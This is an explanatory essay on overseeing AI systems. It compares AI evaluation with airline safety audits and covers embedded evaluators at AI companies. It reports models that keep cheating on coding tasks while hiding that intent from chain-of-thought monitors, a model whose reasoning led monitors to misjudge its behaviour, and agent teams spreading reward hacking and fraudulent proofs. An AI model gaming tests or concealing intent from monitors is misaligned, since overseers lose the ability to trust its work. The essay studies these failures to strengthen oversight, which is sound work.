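Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this problem in 2025 when they trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. A modest amount of this training helped. With too much, the model kept cheating at a significant rate but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, so the monitor became much less useful. They recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

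The developer could instead keep one monitor out of training and use it only to evaluate the trained model, or have people examine a random sample of tasks that the training monitor passed. The separate monitor can also become less reliable if the developer discards every version of the model that it flags and keeps trying until one passes, because this selects for models that satisfy that monitor too.

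Monitors can also fail without any such training. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, those that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed Mythos 5's behaviour because its reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Normalization of deviance is hard to study in an airline because nobody can assign crews to work with colleagues who skip checks. Researchers can do this with AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models.

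The agents had to write code that would be checked by several tests, one of them faulty. Honest agents could report the faulty test or accept that their correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each member's code and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated, even though the record was still empty and teammates could not yet have set a bad example. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents with an empty record received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The first cheating was therefore a response to the measure, much like the behaviour of airline employees offered a bonus for punctuality.

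In later experiments, among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

This partly resembles the first officer who learns from a captain to skip the altitude cross-check and then carries the habit to other crews. Crews adopt a shortcut because it seems to work, but the agents seem to have imitated the teammate's cheat even when it failed, since Vaid found that rejecting the cheat gave little protection. The agents' instructions also still contained the rule against cheating, whereas pilots in a fleet whose practices have drifted may no longer recognise that they are breaking a rule.

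Agents built on the same model also share its weaknesses, so one example may affect nearly all of them at once. Pilots have different training and experience, and some will object. But unlike an airline, which cannot erase its pilots' memories of how their colleagues fly, an operator can delete a shared record or restart the agents. This should remove a habit that depends on what the agents have just read.

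Less controlled cases suggest that the effect also occurs outside Vaid's tasks. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents assigned to prove mathematical statements on a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. In another incident, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that those agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the apparent spread may therefore be a selection effect.

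### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers also know when outsiders are examining them, and they have often controlled what the outsiders could see and publish. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

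Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and the risk also depends on the company's monitors and how it responds to warnings. The paper also cites evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognize when it is being tested. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine training records, past incidents and the company's own tests.

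Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

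OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each on a particular subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | LOSA observers | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
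|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The cockpit on scheduled flights | Employee-like access, including internal tools | Selected models, tests, documents and past transcripts |
| Consent | Each crew can refuse | The company agrees to the arrangement | The company approves the staff and any additional access |
| Publication | The airline receives results for the fleet | METR publishes its own findings | Transluce publishes its own findings, but nothing on internal-only models |
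| What is left out | Names, dates and flight numbers | Confidential information that Anthropic redacts | Confidential information that OpenAI redacts |
| Possible consequences | New procedures or training, but no discipline | Public criticism | Public criticism, with the full findings going to a board committee |

LOSA protects crews by keeping them anonymous, so that the airline can learn what they do. Embedded evaluation protects the company by redacting its information from the public report, but the public still knows which company the report is about. A LOSA observer can also promise a crew that nothing will happen to them, whereas an evaluator cannot promise a company that its report will have no consequences, because part of the report's purpose is to influence the company or its regulators.

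Employees are more like the pilots, in that they may know about a shortcut that never appears in a document but mention it only if they trust the evaluator. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Employees who expect this may be reluctant to speak. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also criticised the evaluators' lack of access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

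Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this rule and two protections. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

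### Which limits embedded evaluators can address

Past records are the best protection against an observer effect, because a company cannot change how it has already trained a model. OpenAI plans to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. This should be more representative than a demonstration prepared for visitors. But it is only one run, and staff may take more care with future runs if they expect evaluators to choose the largest.

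Evaluators with broad access can also notice metric gaming more easily. If a model scores just below a danger threshold, they can investigate whether the company changed the test, tried several versions or left out an unfavourable result. An evaluator who sees only the final score cannot tell whether any of this happened. Narrow access also leaves more room for displacement, in which a company improves the part under review and neglects the rest.

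Conversations and daily contact with staff are an evaluator's main advantage in detecting drift that leaves no record. An evaluator who stays for months may hear that staff routinely dismiss a certain alarm. Staff may also return to their usual behavior, as the clinicians in Tanzania did. But an evaluator who stays long enough could come to see the company's shortcuts as normal too.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners. LOSA also has an outside check, because the pilots' association is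 a party to the agreement.

Evaluators can make a company's control over them more visible. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This serves the same purpose as counting the crews who refuse a LOSA observer. Readers still can't see the evidence lost to a refusal, but they know that some is missing.

Payment is another potential source of pressure. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs for the pilot and provides equipment and workspace, but Transluce accepts no other payment from the company for it. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. It acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation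 and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

### The first results

On 5 November 2026, METR published the first major result of its deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

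Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, so readers know how much is missing, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. When a committee of the UK Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to provide the full report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

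Some evidence suggests that METR could still disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A published disagreement over a threshold is more useful than general praise because a company has an incentive to judge such thresholds in its own favour.

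Outsiders have also found faults in the companies' monitoring. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, found other vulnerabilities in October. Preparing for outside review can help too. Anthropic discovered the transcripts containing the fourth cybersecurity incident while assembling material for METR.

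These results show that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, but not that embedding them makes the company safer. OpenAI's programme is too new to help show whether it does. Transluce's six weeks were due to start only in early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project.

A company could estimate what its evaluators miss by withholding its own list of known problems and comparing the lists afterwards. Suppose the company lists 20 problems, the evaluators find 18, and 12 appear on both lists. Capture–recapture would estimate the total at 20 × 18 / 12 = 30, so four problems would be missing from both lists. As with the seeded commands, the estimate would be too low if both groups tend to find the same problems.
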